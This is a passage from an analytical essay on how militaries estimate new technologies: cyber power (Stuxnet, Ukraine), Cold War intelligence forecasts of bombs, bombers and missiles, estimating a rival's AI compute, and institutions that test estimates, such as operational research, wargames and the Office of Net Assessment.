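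The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker. One expert called Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, the cyber equivalent of dropping the atom bomb. But nuclear deterrence works because everybody has seen what the bomb does and an enemy can't remove the danger by updating its software. A state that wants to deter with a cyber weapon has to reveal enough about it to be believed, but not so much that the enemy can block it.

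### Stuxnet and the skeptics

Stuxnet, which most accounts attribute to the United States and Israel, attacked the uranium enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. It changed how fast they spun so that they wore out early, while showing the operators normal readings. This was meant to make the sabotage look like ordinary breakdowns.

Reid reports widely different estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program: five years according to the security company Kaspersky, about two according to American intelligence, and none according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, because Iran sped up production on unaffected centrifuges. Some analysts thought the attack had helped Iran by prompting it to replace aging equipment. Experts disagree this much about the most closely studied cyber attack, so official estimates of attacks that nobody has tried deserve very little confidence.

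In "Cyber War Will Not Take Place" (2012), the political scientist Thomas Rid argued that an act of war must be potentially lethal, serve as a means to an end, and have a political purpose. No known cyber attack met all three conditions, so Rid classed the attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion. According to a summary in The Wilson Quarterly (2012), he also argued that Stuxnet showed how hard attacking was becoming, because its makers needed superb intelligence about the plant and probably a great deal of money. His argument about difficulty matters more than his definition of war, since an attack could do a country great harm without counting as war.

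Erik Gartzke argued in "The Myth of Cyberwar" (2013) that cyber attacks do only temporary damage unless soldiers take advantage of it, because defenders can usually repair a disabled network. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor so that it could seize territory elsewhere while the American fleet was out of action, whereas a state with no forces ready to exploit a cyber attack would mostly just anger its victim. Gartzke therefore expected cyber weapons to benefit countries that were already strong. Jon Lindsay reached a similar conclusion from Stuxnet. The attackers had to work slowly to stay hidden, which limited the damage they could do, and planning the operation took resources that only a major power was likely to have.

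These arguments challenged the common belief that attackers have a built-in advantage in cyberspace. Rebecca Slayton went further in 2017, arguing that there is no single balance between attack and defense. The balance depends on what each side wants, what it has to spend, and above all how skillfully its organizations manage complicated technology. The same hackers may fail against a bank that promptly installs software fixes but succeed against a hospital that doesn't. Slayton estimated that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran, though both sides probably valued the outcome so highly that the cost hardly mattered.

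If Slayton is right, an officer has to estimate cyber power by asking who runs the networks on both sides and how well, rather than by listing weapons.

### Gains that stop short of war

Other scholars, including Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, accepted much of this but argued that states use cyber operations mainly to gain advantages without fighting. Each theft of a weapon design or personnel file may be too small to justify retaliation, but hundreds of them could shift the balance of power between two countries. In 2015, for example, the US government disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen background records on about 21.5 million people, many of whom had applied for security clearances. The absence of a cyber Pearl Harbor would not show that operations like these are unimportant.

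The Pentagon adopted this reasoning in its 2018 cyber strategy. American forces would "defend forward" by disrupting hostile activity at its source, including activity below the level of armed conflict. Cyber Command called its own version "persistent engagement", which *Russia's Countervalue Cyber Approach* (Wilde, 2024) describes as constant, proactive contact with adversaries in cyberspace. That November the command reportedly cut off internet access at a Russian company that had spread propaganda during the 2016 election.

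It is hard to say whether the policy works. The 2018 congressional elections passed without a major foreign disruption, but perhaps Russia had not planned one. A later intrusion doesn't show that the policy failed, because supporters can say there would have been more intrusions without it. They may be right about cumulative effects, but they have not said what evidence would change their minds.

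Skeptics can also set an unfair test. Lonergan and Poznansky (2023) point out in *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* that sanctions, bombing and threats of force usually fail to coerce too. Leaders still use them because the alternatives seem worse. A fair judgment of cyber coercion would compare its success rate with the rates for these other tools. It would also count the intelligence lost by attacking, since using a secret way into a network often closes it.

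### Hacking and fighting in Ukraine, 2014 to 2016

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and backed an armed rebellion in eastern Ukraine. Many people expected a full-fledged cyber war, according to the director of NATO's cyber defense center in a NATO CCDCOE volume, but it did not come. The Daily Signal's *How Russia's Cyberattacks Have Affected Ukraine* quotes Martin Libicki of RAND, who observed in the same volume that there had been no cyber attacks on critical infrastructure. On December 23, 2015, the year the volume came out, hackers cut off electricity to parts of Ukraine for several hours.

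Kostyuk and Zhukov tested directly whether cyber attacks affected the fighting. They collected 1,841 cyber attacks by the two sides and 26,289 violent events, keeping only those that more than one source had reported. Their model predicts each day's events from both sides' recent actions online and on the ground. If cyber attacks worked as coercion, the enemy's violence should have fallen after a burst of them.

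In Ukraine, ground attacks by one side reliably led to more by the other, but cyber attacks had no clear effect on violence and never accounted for more than 2% of its variation. The hackers did not respond to each other either. Data on 682 cyber attacks in Syria's civil war gave much the same result. One Ukrainian hacker leader insisted that Russia closely coordinated its hacking with its fighting, but the data did not show this, which suggests that participants' accounts can be unreliable.

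Most of the attacks were minor, such as flooding a website with traffic until it stopped working. Kostyuk and Zhukov also left out long-running espionage whose intensity did not vary over time, though an army may benefit most from stolen information. Some of their weekly figures for a longer period show links between hacking and fighting, in both directions, so their result is strongest for effects over a few days. They compared cyber operations to air power in the First World War, when armies had aircraft but had not learned to use them fully. That could prove right, but it is a forecast they can't test with their data.

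### The 2022 invasion

Before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, some analysts predicted a cyber campaign of "shock and awe" that might break Ukraine's defenses or its will to fight. Others thought a destructive cyberattack could push Kyiv into concessions before any fighting.

About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers broke into a network run by the American satellite company Viasat and disabled tens of thousands of modems, including some that the Ukrainian military used. The timing suggests a serious attempt to help the ground forces. Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian cybersecurity official, at first appeared to describe a huge loss of communications. He later told the journalist Kim Zetter that the attack had not had a huge effect on the military, which used the satellite link as a backup. Anyone who assessed the attack in March 2022 would have judged it much more effective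 than someone who waited until September.

Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment concluded in December 2022 that Russia's cyber attacks may have modestly helped its initial invasion of Ukraine but had since done negligible damage. Ordinary radio jamming gave Russian troops a clearer advantage near Kyiv. Defenders also stopped some cyber attacks. GLOBSEC (2023), a Slovak think tank, describes how Ukraine's computer emergency team and the security company ESET protected a high-voltage substation from Industroyer2, a new version of the program hackers had used against the country's power grid in 2016.

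Most of Russia's attacks hit civilian services, apparently to wear down morale. Wilde compares them to bombing cities and thinks they backfired in the same way, by making Ukrainians angrier and bringing in foreign help. In December 2023 Russian military intelligence knocked out Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile network. The company restored service within days, and by attacking, the Russians gave up access they could have kept using to spy.

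The war is much stronger evidence than the quiet years before it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that cyber attacks can cripple a country in wartime. Even a state with that ability has little reason to use it in peacetime, so a peacetime year without a crippling attack might be 98% likely if the claim is true and certain if it is false. Twenty such years should lower the estimate only from 50% to 40%. If the claim is true, an attacker in a major war might fail to cripple its enemy 30% of the time. One major war without a crippling attack should therefore lower the estimate from 40% to about 17%.

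The 30% is a guess, and it should be higher if Russia held back. Russian leaders expected to take over the country quickly and may have wanted its phone networks and power stations intact. They also kept the invasion plan secret from many of their own people, which left little time to prepare.

One can reasonably conclude that Russian cyber attacks were a poor substitute for missiles and failed to coerce Ukraine. The war also supports Slayton's argument about skill, because Ukraine had eight years of practice and a lot of foreign help. But it doesn't show that a less prepared country would defend itself as well, or that China or the United States would attack as Russia did. Another Carnegie Endowment paper, by Ariel Levite, stresses how differently states plan and organize these operations. The war also doesn't show how much either side has gained from espionage, because only a few Russian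 and Ukrainian officials could know that.

### How organizations shape beliefs about cyber power

Combat has supplied so little evidence that officials' confidence must partly come from elsewhere. In the survey experiment described earlier, Cyber Command officials rated cyber and conventional weapons about equally useful for coercion. Reid's surveys of the public and of 64 cyber experts, most of them in or around the US military, help explain why attack seems so attractive.

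Reid asked members of the public how best to strengthen American defenses, varying only whether the question was about air, land, sea or cyberspace. About 34% chose probing the enemy when asked about cyberspace, compared with 6% to 9% when asked about air, land or sea. People were also more likely to call an American intrusion into a foreign network defensive when its stated purpose was to improve American cybersecurity (61%) than when it was to gather general intelligence (39%).

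Most of the experts called an American intrusion defensive if it served cybersecurity, but 83% called an enemy's intrusion offensive even when it had the same purpose. Only 18 people answered the question about the enemy, so the exact figure is unreliable. If officials on both sides think this way, each will see its own spying as protection and the other's as preparation for an attack.

Reid expected both groups to prefer an offensive strategy for the next decade, but only the experts did. Of the experts, 62.5% chose it, compared with 38.5% of the public. That gap is too large to be chance alone, even with so few experts, but Reid recruited them personally, and they may have known something the public did not. Like Cyber Command's officials, they may also have held these views before they joined.

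The Army's creation of a cyber branch in 2014 shows an organization's influence more directly. No defeat in a cyber war forced the decision. *Cultural Change in Military Organizations* describes how officers campaigning for the branch deliberately presented hacking as a form of combat. They talked about "maneuver" and "fires" in cyberspace and avoided the name "cyber corps" because it sounded like a support branch. They designed a badge of crossed lightning bolts to resemble the infantry's crossed rifles. The Army accepted the argument and classed the branch with infantry and armor.

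This supports the earlier suggestion that a technology's supporters describe it as a weapon to raise its standing. These officers may well have believed what they said, since some thought of themselves as fighting the enemy every day. But someone who learns about cyber operations through comparisons to artillery will probably expect them to have the same effects as artillery.

The reformers had less success in changing how the Army managed careers. They wanted some specialists to be able to write code for 25 years without seeking command, but the Army kept promoting generalists and has struggled to put technically skilled people in charge. Slayton argues that the Army changed the wrong thing, because skill affects cyber power far more than a badge does. The study relies heavily on interviews with the reformers, who naturally think the Army should have listened to them more.

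### AI and the cost of an attack

AI could weaken the skeptics' argument about cost, because it can now do some of the work that made Stuxnet so demanding. In *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in July 2025, the former US Navy secretary argued that AI automates both attacks on software and its defense. The first side to automate this work can repair its own systems and plant hidden access in an opponent's, an advantage Danzig called significant but perishable. He also thought that the Pentagon underweighted cyber operations because each service directs its budget and promotions toward its own kind of warfare.

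Danzig did not say whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. He expected it to become a new form of armament that would keep evolving, and thought that moving first would matter either way. He also expected hidden access to deter opponents, but it can deter them only if they know about it, and then they will look for it.

If AI makes flaws cheap to find, it will weaken the claim that only rich states can afford sophisticated attacks, and it will favor the organizations that install fixes fastest. But attackers would still have to learn how a particular air defense network works, and shutting down a government's phones still might not make it give in. Evidence that AI is finding more flaws should therefore make officials more confident that attackers can get into a network, but not much more confident about what they would achieve in a war.

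## Estimating how far a rival has got

Officers who are unsure what their own cyber weapons would do in a war know even less about a rival's. Most secret weapons raise the same problem, so intelligence analysts have to estimate a rival's progress from outside. They usually base the estimate on the materials the rival has, the tests it conducts, how fast its factories could produce the weapon, and how long their own country took to do the same work.

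All four can mislead. Analysts who count raw materials may not know about a new mine. A successful test shows that a weapon works, but not how many the rival will buy. A factory's capacity shows what a government could order, which may be far more than it wants. And analysts who use their own program as a model may assume that the rival started later than it did, or that it made a decision it never made. American analysts made all of these mistakes about nuclear weapons between 1939 and 1961.

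### The German bomb

Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, calls the American fear of a German bomb reasonable. Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that a uranium atom can split and release energy, and by June 1939 the physicist Siegfried Flügge was discussing uses of the discovery in a German journal. Peter Debye, who had run Berlin's leading physics institute, reached America in January 1940. He said that he had lost his post and that practically every German who knew atomic physics was going in and out of the institute. In 1941, more than a year before American physicists achieved a chain reaction, Leo Szilard heard that the Germans already had one going. By 1942, American scientists' estimates of Germany's lead ranged from six months to three years.

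The chain reaction story was false. The rest was accurate, but it showed only that German scientists were able and interested. In June 1942 they decided that separating the kind of uranium needed for a bomb was too difficult in wartime, and turned to reactors for powering ships. Their leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, later estimated that German nuclear research cost about 5 million marks in total, compared with 200 or 300 million for rockets. In August 1942 the US government set up the Manhattan Project to build an atomic bomb. American officials had assumed that Germany would also try to build one.

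General Groves sent a mission called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies to find out how far the Germans had got toward an atomic bomb. In September 1944 its members learned in Brussels that a Belgian mining company had shipped more than 1,000 tons of refined uranium to Germany since 1940, which would have been alarming on its own. Two months later, in Strasbourg, they found German physicists' papers, much of it unclassified gossip between colleagues. The gossip was better evidence than the uranium because it showed what the scientists were doing. According to the Nuclear Museum, Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon.

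The news did not stop the American program. By then the bomb was less than a year from completion and the war with Japan was still going on. People at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, knew that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb, but the CERN Courier notes that few of them asked whether to continue. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, was one of the few, and he left after learning that the Germans had given up. The Nuclear Museum recounts that he remembered Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's true purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. This is one man's memory, but if it is right, the head of the program already had a reason to continue that did not depend on Germany.

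### The Soviet bomb

Early American forecasts of a Soviet bomb differed widely. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and his deputy, James Conant, warned that any technically capable country could catch up in three or four years. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need twenty. He expected it to run short of uranium because Britain and the United States were quietly buying up the world's best ore.

The job of forecasting then passed to the Office of Reports and Estimates, which became part of the new CIA in 1947. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces its forecasts. In October 1946 the office expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Further analysis made the forecast more precise but less accurate. By July 1948 the office gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. It repeated those dates on August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviet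 Union tested a bomb.

The main mistake was to underestimate the Soviet uranium supply. Analysts relied on prewar geological surveys, which showed little good ore on Soviet territory, and did not know that the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals. In early 1947, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure was useful for extracting uranium metal, and 30 tons a month could support the production of up to 60 tons of metal a month. The office's analysts recognized in June 1947 that the figures pointed to two large reactors for making plutonium, a bomb material. But they trusted the older evidence about ore, and decided that the Soviets did not have enough for such a project, so it could not be going well.

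Steury also blames the analysts for using the American program as a timetable. Judging by the dates, the timetable was quite good but the starting point was wrong. In June 1947 the analysts assumed that the Soviets had, at best, a small experimental reactor like the one American physicists had started in December 1942. The Americans tested a bomb 31 months after starting that reactor, and 31 months from June 1947 is January 1950, the analysts' worst case. The first Soviet reactor had actually started on December 25, 1946, and the Soviets tested a bomb 32 months later. The close match is partly luck, since the Soviets had worse ore but also American designs from their spies. Still, the worst-case date was only about four months too late, and the analysts then moved away from it.

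Some of the evidence was ambiguous. The CIA's July 1948 memorandum, reproduced in the Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, mentions that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress. That might have meant that the program was failing, or that Stalin was about to give it whatever it needed.

Houghton adds an organizational cause. Officials dismantled much of Groves's successful intelligence group after the war, and rebuilt it slowly because they thought they had years to spare. Their low estimate of Soviet progress weakened the intelligence work that might have corrected it. Lewis Strauss, an atomic energy commissioner, did not rely on the forecast and wanted a way to detect foreign tests. The National Security Archive describes an interim monitoring network that was running routinely by the spring of 1949. An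 American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet test within days.

### The bomber gap

In 1955 the Soviets flew their new heavy bomber, the Bison, at an air display near Moscow. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten aircraft apparently flew past again in different formations, so observers counted about twenty. Some of any air force's planes are always under repair, so twenty in the air suggested a fleet of up to forty.

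The trick can explain an error of thirty aircraft, but the forecasts were soon wrong by hundreds. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written for President Eisenhower's staff, compares two of them. In 1957 the intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to have 400 to 600 heavy bombers and refueling tankers in 1960. A year later they expected 100 to 200. By February 1960 their forecast for the middle of that year was 135 heavy bombers.

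The large numbers came from reasoning about what Soviet leaders must want. In their 1956 estimate, which the CIA history reprints, the agencies argued that the Soviets would feel obliged to strengthen their ability to hit American nuclear forces, and would have to build many bombers because missiles would not be ready in time. A hurried reader would have remembered the number without the agencies' caveats. The agencies warned that the Soviets might concentrate on missiles instead, which they did. They also said they could not be confident in their forecast, although they thought the Soviets could acquire these forces and probably would.

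Photographs corrected estimates of the existing Soviet bomber fleet before they corrected forecasts of its growth. In the summer of 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet airfields, and the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* reports that the pictures disproved an Air Force claim of almost 100 Bisons. Yet the forecast of 400 to 600 came the following year. The pictures showed what the Soviets had already built, so analysts could still believe that production was about to speed up.

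### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, before the United States had a successful one. In 1958 the agencies thought it could have 500 by 1962, or possibly by 1961. Their later estimates for mid-1961 kept falling as the date approached:

| When estimated | Main estimate of missiles on launchers | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
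| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | Low end of 140–200 |
| August 1960 | 150 (CIA) | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | No separate figure |

The February 1960 figure, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, was based partly on an estimate of how many missiles the Soviets would need to destroy American bomber bases and other targets. Analysts took this as a guide to how many the Soviets were planning to build. They assumed that Soviet leaders wanted the force that would most worry an American planner.

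The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) sets out the more detailed argument that analysts had by June 1961. One large factory could make 10 to 15 missiles a month after 18 months of preparation. If it had started in early 1959, it would have made about 200 to 300 by mid-1961. Tests, space launches and other uses would have left 125 to 200 for the armed forces. But the analysts thought launch sites limited the force more than missiles did, and they had not found the factory or positively identified any launch site apart from the test range. Their final figure of 50 to 100 launchers depended heavily on what they called their sense of the program's tempo.

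The Army and Navy thought the failure to find missile sites was evidence against a large deployment. The Soviet missile was about twice the size of the American Atlas and needed railway lines, fuel stores and heavy equipment, so somebody should have noticed one. The Air Force replied that the Soviets were extremely secretive and that American intelligence had covered only part of their country.

Resolving the dispute depended on knowing how good the search was. Suppose there were either 15 launch complexes or 2, and each had an independent 20% chance of being found. The chance of finding none would be about 4% if there were 15 and 64% if there were 2, so a failed search would be about 18 times as likely with the smaller number. If each complex had only a 5% chance of being found, a failed search would be only about twice as likely with the smaller number, and the Air Force could reasonably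 have given the result little weight. But the Air Force also argued that although some of the sites it suspected might turn out to be mistakes, "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them". Someone who reasons that way will not lower their estimate, however many suspected sites turn out to be empty.

In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The published text, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), omits the source of the new evidence, but historians know that much of it came from Corona, a satellite that dropped capsules of film to earth. Many areas suspected of holding launchers were empty. The Soviets had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better one. Later accounts put the number of launchers outside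 the test range at about four, so even the lower figure may have been slightly high.

### Did the services see the threats they needed?

The Air Force bought America's bombers and long-range land-based missiles, and it gave the highest figure in three of the four estimates. In February 1960 its figure for mid-1961 was within the agreed range, but it expected 640 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1963, compared with 350 to 450 in the main estimate. It cut its numbers after the satellite photographs, but they remained well above everyone else's. This pattern fits the idea that a service tends to see the threat that justifies its own programs.

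The Army and Navy fit that theory badly. A large Soviet missile force would have helped the Army argue for Nike Zeus, its missile defense, and helped the Navy argue for missile submarines, which could survive an attack that destroyed bomber bases. Yet they gave the lowest figures. Perhaps they feared that a missile gap would send even more money to the Air Force. But if self-interest can explain both high and low estimates, we can't infer much about motives from the numbers alone. The State Department, which had no missile program that needed funding, gave an estimate of 75 to 125 in June 1961, higher than the majority's.

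In a note to the August 1960 estimate (State Department, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*), the Army's intelligence chief complained that the agencies were rejecting negative evidence as insufficient, and that this led to "unrealistic over-estimation". He was right, but even the Army and Navy then expected 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, more than the 75 to 125 that the agencies forecast after seeing the photographs.

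### Were high estimates prudent?

A defender of the high estimates could say that underestimating the Soviet force would have been much worse than overestimating it. If a large force was only 20% likely, but being unprepared for it would do ten times as much damage as preparing would cost, it made sense to prepare. That is a good argument for keeping some bombers in the air, but it doesn't make the large force any more likely.

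In June 1961, the State Department's intelligence director wanted the president to see both the probable size of the Soviet force (75 to 125 launchers) and the largest size the evidence allowed (200), and criticized his colleagues for giving only the first. The Army had drawn a similar distinction in 1960. It believed the Soviets could launch only a few missiles in an emergency, but thought it prudent to plan as if they had a working force. Giving both figures lets a government prepare for the worst case without assuming it is true. It also makes the drawbacks of caution easier to see, including the chance that a rival will respond to the preparations.

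Prudence can't explain the whole record, because analysts underestimated how close the Soviet Union was to a bomb. In 1948 they called mid-1950 the earliest date that was even "remotely possible", but the first Soviet test came about ten months before that. Their successors had lived through that surprise, which probably made them more afraid of underestimating a rival.

Analysts underestimated a rival when they doubted it could do something, as with Soviet uranium. They overestimated it when they accepted that it could and assumed it would, as with the German bomb and Soviet bombers and missiles. But four famous mistakes are not a fair sample of their estimates. The same agencies estimated in 1961 that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe. Satellite photographs supported that number, and Soviet leaders were building about as many as the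 analysts had assumed.

### What satellites changed

Satellites were so useful for tracking ICBMs because launch sites were large, fixed, and took 18 to 24 months to build. Analysts could now count sites instead of guessing the number of missiles from assumed factory production. They could also see new sites before they were ready, so they could forecast reasonably well for about two years. In September 1961, they sensibly declined to give figures beyond mid-1963.

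Satellite photographs couldn't reveal a decision the Soviets hadn't yet made. In March 1963, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), the agencies saw no sign that the Soviets were trying to match American numbers of intercontinental weapons. The Soviets may not have been trying to at the time, but by about 1970 they had more ICBMs than the United States.

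### Counting an AI program

Large data centers are the part of an AI program that most resembles a missile site. They stay in one place, take months or years to build, and need power lines and cooling equipment that a satellite can photograph. A site's power supply also limits how many chips it can run. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and cooling, a 100-megawatt site can run about 70,000. But a photograph doesn't show whether those chips are training a powerful model, answering customers' questions or running an online shop.

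Analysts can also try to count a rival's chips from factory output, customs records and sales. These counts can go wrong in the same ways as counts of uranium. A country may smuggle chips, rent them abroad or make more at home than outsiders think. In 1948 American analysts believed that Western export controls were holding back Soviet atomic plants, and a government that restricts chip exports today will be tempted to assume that its controls are working.

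Staff are harder to count, though papers, job advertisements and travel reveal who is working on what. A halt in publishing can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American scientists were no longer publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb program. But AI companies also stop publishing for commercial reasons, so their silence is weaker evidence of a military project.

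Published models are in one way better evidence than a missile test, because a foreign analyst can download and try some of them. But they show only the minimum that a rival can do. The rival may have a stronger unreleased model, and finishing its training would not send traces across the border like the radioactive dust from a nuclear test. A good published model also doesn't show that the rival's armed forces know how to use it.

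How much a rival gets out of its chips is the hardest thing to estimate. Suppose analysts know the number of chips to within a factor of 1.5, but know the share used for training and the efficiency of the methods only to within a factor of 3 each. If all three estimates are too high, or all too low, the resulting figure for effective computing power could be wrong by a factor of more than 13. Theft could make even a correct figure misleading. After Soviet spies obtained American bomb designs, the Soviet Union still had to make the plutonium, but a country that steals a finished AI model can copy it and run it on computers it already has, without building anything new that a satellite could photograph.

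## Institutions that test military estimates

Butt could correct Bomber Command's claims because he did not work for it and because Cherwell would take his figures to Churchill. Institutions that check military estimates similarly depend on a reviewer with no stake in the answer and a reader with the power to act on it, but many have had only one of the two.

### Scientists, testers and dissenters

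Operational research puts scientists inside a command to study the results of real operations. In 1941 the physicist Evan James Williams looked into why British aircraft sank so few German submarines. Crews set their depth charges to explode 100 feet down because they assumed a submarine would see the aircraft coming and dive. Williams found that in about 40% of attacks the submarine was still visible or had only just gone under, and those were the attacks in which crews knew where to aim. Coastal Command moved to much shallower settings, and its attacks became so much deadlier that captured Germans thought the British had a new explosive.

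Patrick Blackett, who had led the same group, had less influence on bombing policy. In 1942 he calculated that Cherwell's forecast of the number of German houses bombers would destroy was six times too high. The government went on bombing cities anyway, and Blackett later wrote that the forecast had been about ten times too high. Changing a depth setting was easy and threatened nobody, whereas accepting Blackett's figure would have weakened the case for a huge bomber force.

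Operational tests are trials by ordinary users under conditions meant to resemble combat. Congress did not trust the services to grade their own weapons, so in 1983 it created the Pentagon's operational test office and had the director report to both the defense secretary and Congress. Two years later, tests showed that the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun, was little better than the weapons the Army already had. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who had been confident that strategic defense would work, cancelled the gun after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion on it.

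Outside scientific panels, such as the Teapot Committee that rescued the Atlas missile program, bring in experts whose careers do not depend on a military service. In October 1949 a panel led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, largely because of what the bomb would do to civilians. Truman overruled it. The panel had also made a forecast with a probability and a date, which was rare. It gave a determined effort a "better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb three years later.

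Legislative auditors can demand documents and publish their findings, but they cannot order a department to do anything. Auditors criticized the GPS program in 1977, but the Pentagon went ahead with it and was right to. The auditors had judged the program against a recommended way of buying equipment, which was a poor guide to how soldiers would use satellite receivers.

In American intelligence estimates, an agency that disagrees can record its own view, as the Army and Navy did over Soviet missiles, but busy readers can skip a dissent even when it is right. An October 2002 estimate concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. The Energy Department, whose laboratories had the most expertise in centrifuges, thought the aluminum tubes Iraq was buying were probably for something else. The public version reduced these objections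 to a remark that some specialists disagreed about the tubes. After the invasion, inspectors found no such program.

### Carriers in the fleet problems

Exercises let an opposing team look for weaknesses that the planners missed. The US Navy held 21 large exercises, called fleet problems, between 1923 and 1940, usually splitting the fleet into two opposing sides. Most admirals in the 1920s expected aircraft carriers to scout for the battleships. In January 1929 Rear Admiral Joseph Reeves took the carrier *Saratoga* and a single cruiser away from the battleships, approached the Panama Canal from an unexpected direction and launched an air attack. The umpires ruled that the attack had destroyed the canal's locks and that the defenders sank the *Saratoga* later that day.

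Both rulings were useful because they suggested that a carrier could strike by surprise far from the battleships, and that it was in great danger once the enemy found it. William Pratt, who had commanded the attacking side, became head of the Navy in 1930 and encouraged officers to experiment with carriers operating on their own. The Navy repeated the exercises nearly every year under different commanders, and officers argued about the results afterwards in front of their colleagues.

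The umpires' rules about bomb damage were guesses, since nobody had dropped a live bomb on a canal lock. The fleet problems were therefore a good test of scouting and timing but a poor test of how much damage an attack would do. They also did not settle the argument about battleships, and battleships remained at the center of the Navy's war plans until 1941.

### The restart of Millennium Challenge

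In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, an exercise that cost about $250 million and combined live troops with computer simulation. The command wanted to test ideas for winning quickly through better information and networks. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing force, which represented a country on the Persian Gulf.

Van Riper expected the Americans to listen to his radios, so he sent orders by motorcycle. When they gave him an ultimatum, he attacked first with missiles and swarms of small boats. Within minutes the simulation showed at least sixteen American ships sunk, including a carrier. The controllers restored the ships and continued the exercise. They later told his team to leave some of its air defenses exposed and to let American transport aircraft land, and Van Riper gave up command in protest.

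The restart itself was reasonable. Thousands of troops were taking part in live drills on fixed dates, and General Peter Pace, the second-ranking American officer, argued that everyone would learn more from another thirteen days of exercise than from stopping. Defenders of the exercise say that the simulation put the ships unrealistically close to shore and modeled their defenses badly. If so, the first result was weaker evidence about a real fleet than it seemed.

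The later restrictions are harder to defend. The command conceded in its own report, which became public years afterwards, that they had grown until they determined the outcome. A victory that the controllers have guaranteed is equally likely whether the ideas behind it are good or bad, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change anybody's mind. Van Riper's main complaint was that the command would treat the victory as proof of those ideas anyway. In 2008 James Mattis, who by then led the command, told it to stop using one of the main ideas, effects-based operations.

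### The Office of Net Assessment

A net assessment compares two sides' military strengths and weaknesses over the long term, including how each would react to the other. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment began in 1973. According to a history published by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, Henry Kissinger and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger agreed to create the office so that the secretary would have independent assessments of the competition with the Soviet Union. Andrew Marshall led it until 2015, with about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million.

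An ordinary intelligence estimate describes the opponent. Marshall wanted to know how the two sides would fare against each other, so his staff also had to consider American weaknesses, training, supply and the opponent's view of the balance. They then looked for trends over decades and for areas where a rival was spending money badly. Marshall preferred diagnosing problems to recommending weapons, so the office had no program of its own to defend.

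One of Marshall's longest arguments was over what the Soviet armed forces cost. In the early 1970s the CIA thought they took 6% to 8% of the country's output, and Marshall insisted this was far too low. In 1976 the agency raised its figure to between 11% and 13%, mainly because it had overrated the efficiency of Soviet arms factories. Although the new figure didn't mean the Soviets had more weapons, they were evidently straining to pay for the ones they had. This strengthened the case for competing in expensive technology, where they would find it hardest to keep up.

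It is hard to tell how much the office influenced decisions. Its admirers credit it with bringing the Soviet idea of a revolution in military affairs to Washington, but many of them worked for it or took its money. The political scientist Eliot Cohen wrote that some of its studies went to only one or two readers (quoted in The New York Times, 2025). The same article notes that the office's high-risk research sometimes produced nothing tangible. Senator Charles Grassley complained for years that the office paid contractors for papers of doubtful value while neglecting the net assessments it existed to write. An office that looks 20 or 30 years ahead should have many ideas that fail, so a few bad papers are weak evidence against it. The Pentagon could resolve some of these questions by declassifying the assessments of the 1970s and 1980s and scoring them.

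Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth closed the office on March 13, 2025. In a memo obtained by Breaking Defense (2025), he reassigned its staff and cancelled its contracts. The Pentagon's statement, reproduced by Small Wars Journal, also promised a plan to rebuild the office "in alignment with the Department's strategic priorities". Such alignment could mean sensible direction from the office's main customer or fewer unwelcome conclusions. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, argued that the closure would make the Pentagon focus more on short-term concerns and weaken its understanding of China.

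According to the March 2026 version of the encyclopedia article *Office of Net Assessment*, the Pentagon has since restored the office with a smaller budget. An encyclopedia entry is weak evidence, and this one does not show whether the restored office has Marshall's independence or his access to the secretary.

### What better checks would cost in time

Lin ends his article on military optimism with recommendations for how the Pentagon should buy weapons. Most would make it harder to rely on an early, hopeful estimate without examining it, and each would add time in a different way.

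| Recommendation | Cost in speed |
|---|---|
| Advocates state the period over which to judge a technology, for example from the first money to full operational use | Very little, though they can no longer declare victory after a good demonstration |
| Managers have technical training | Posts stay empty longer while the Pentagon competes with industry for engineers |
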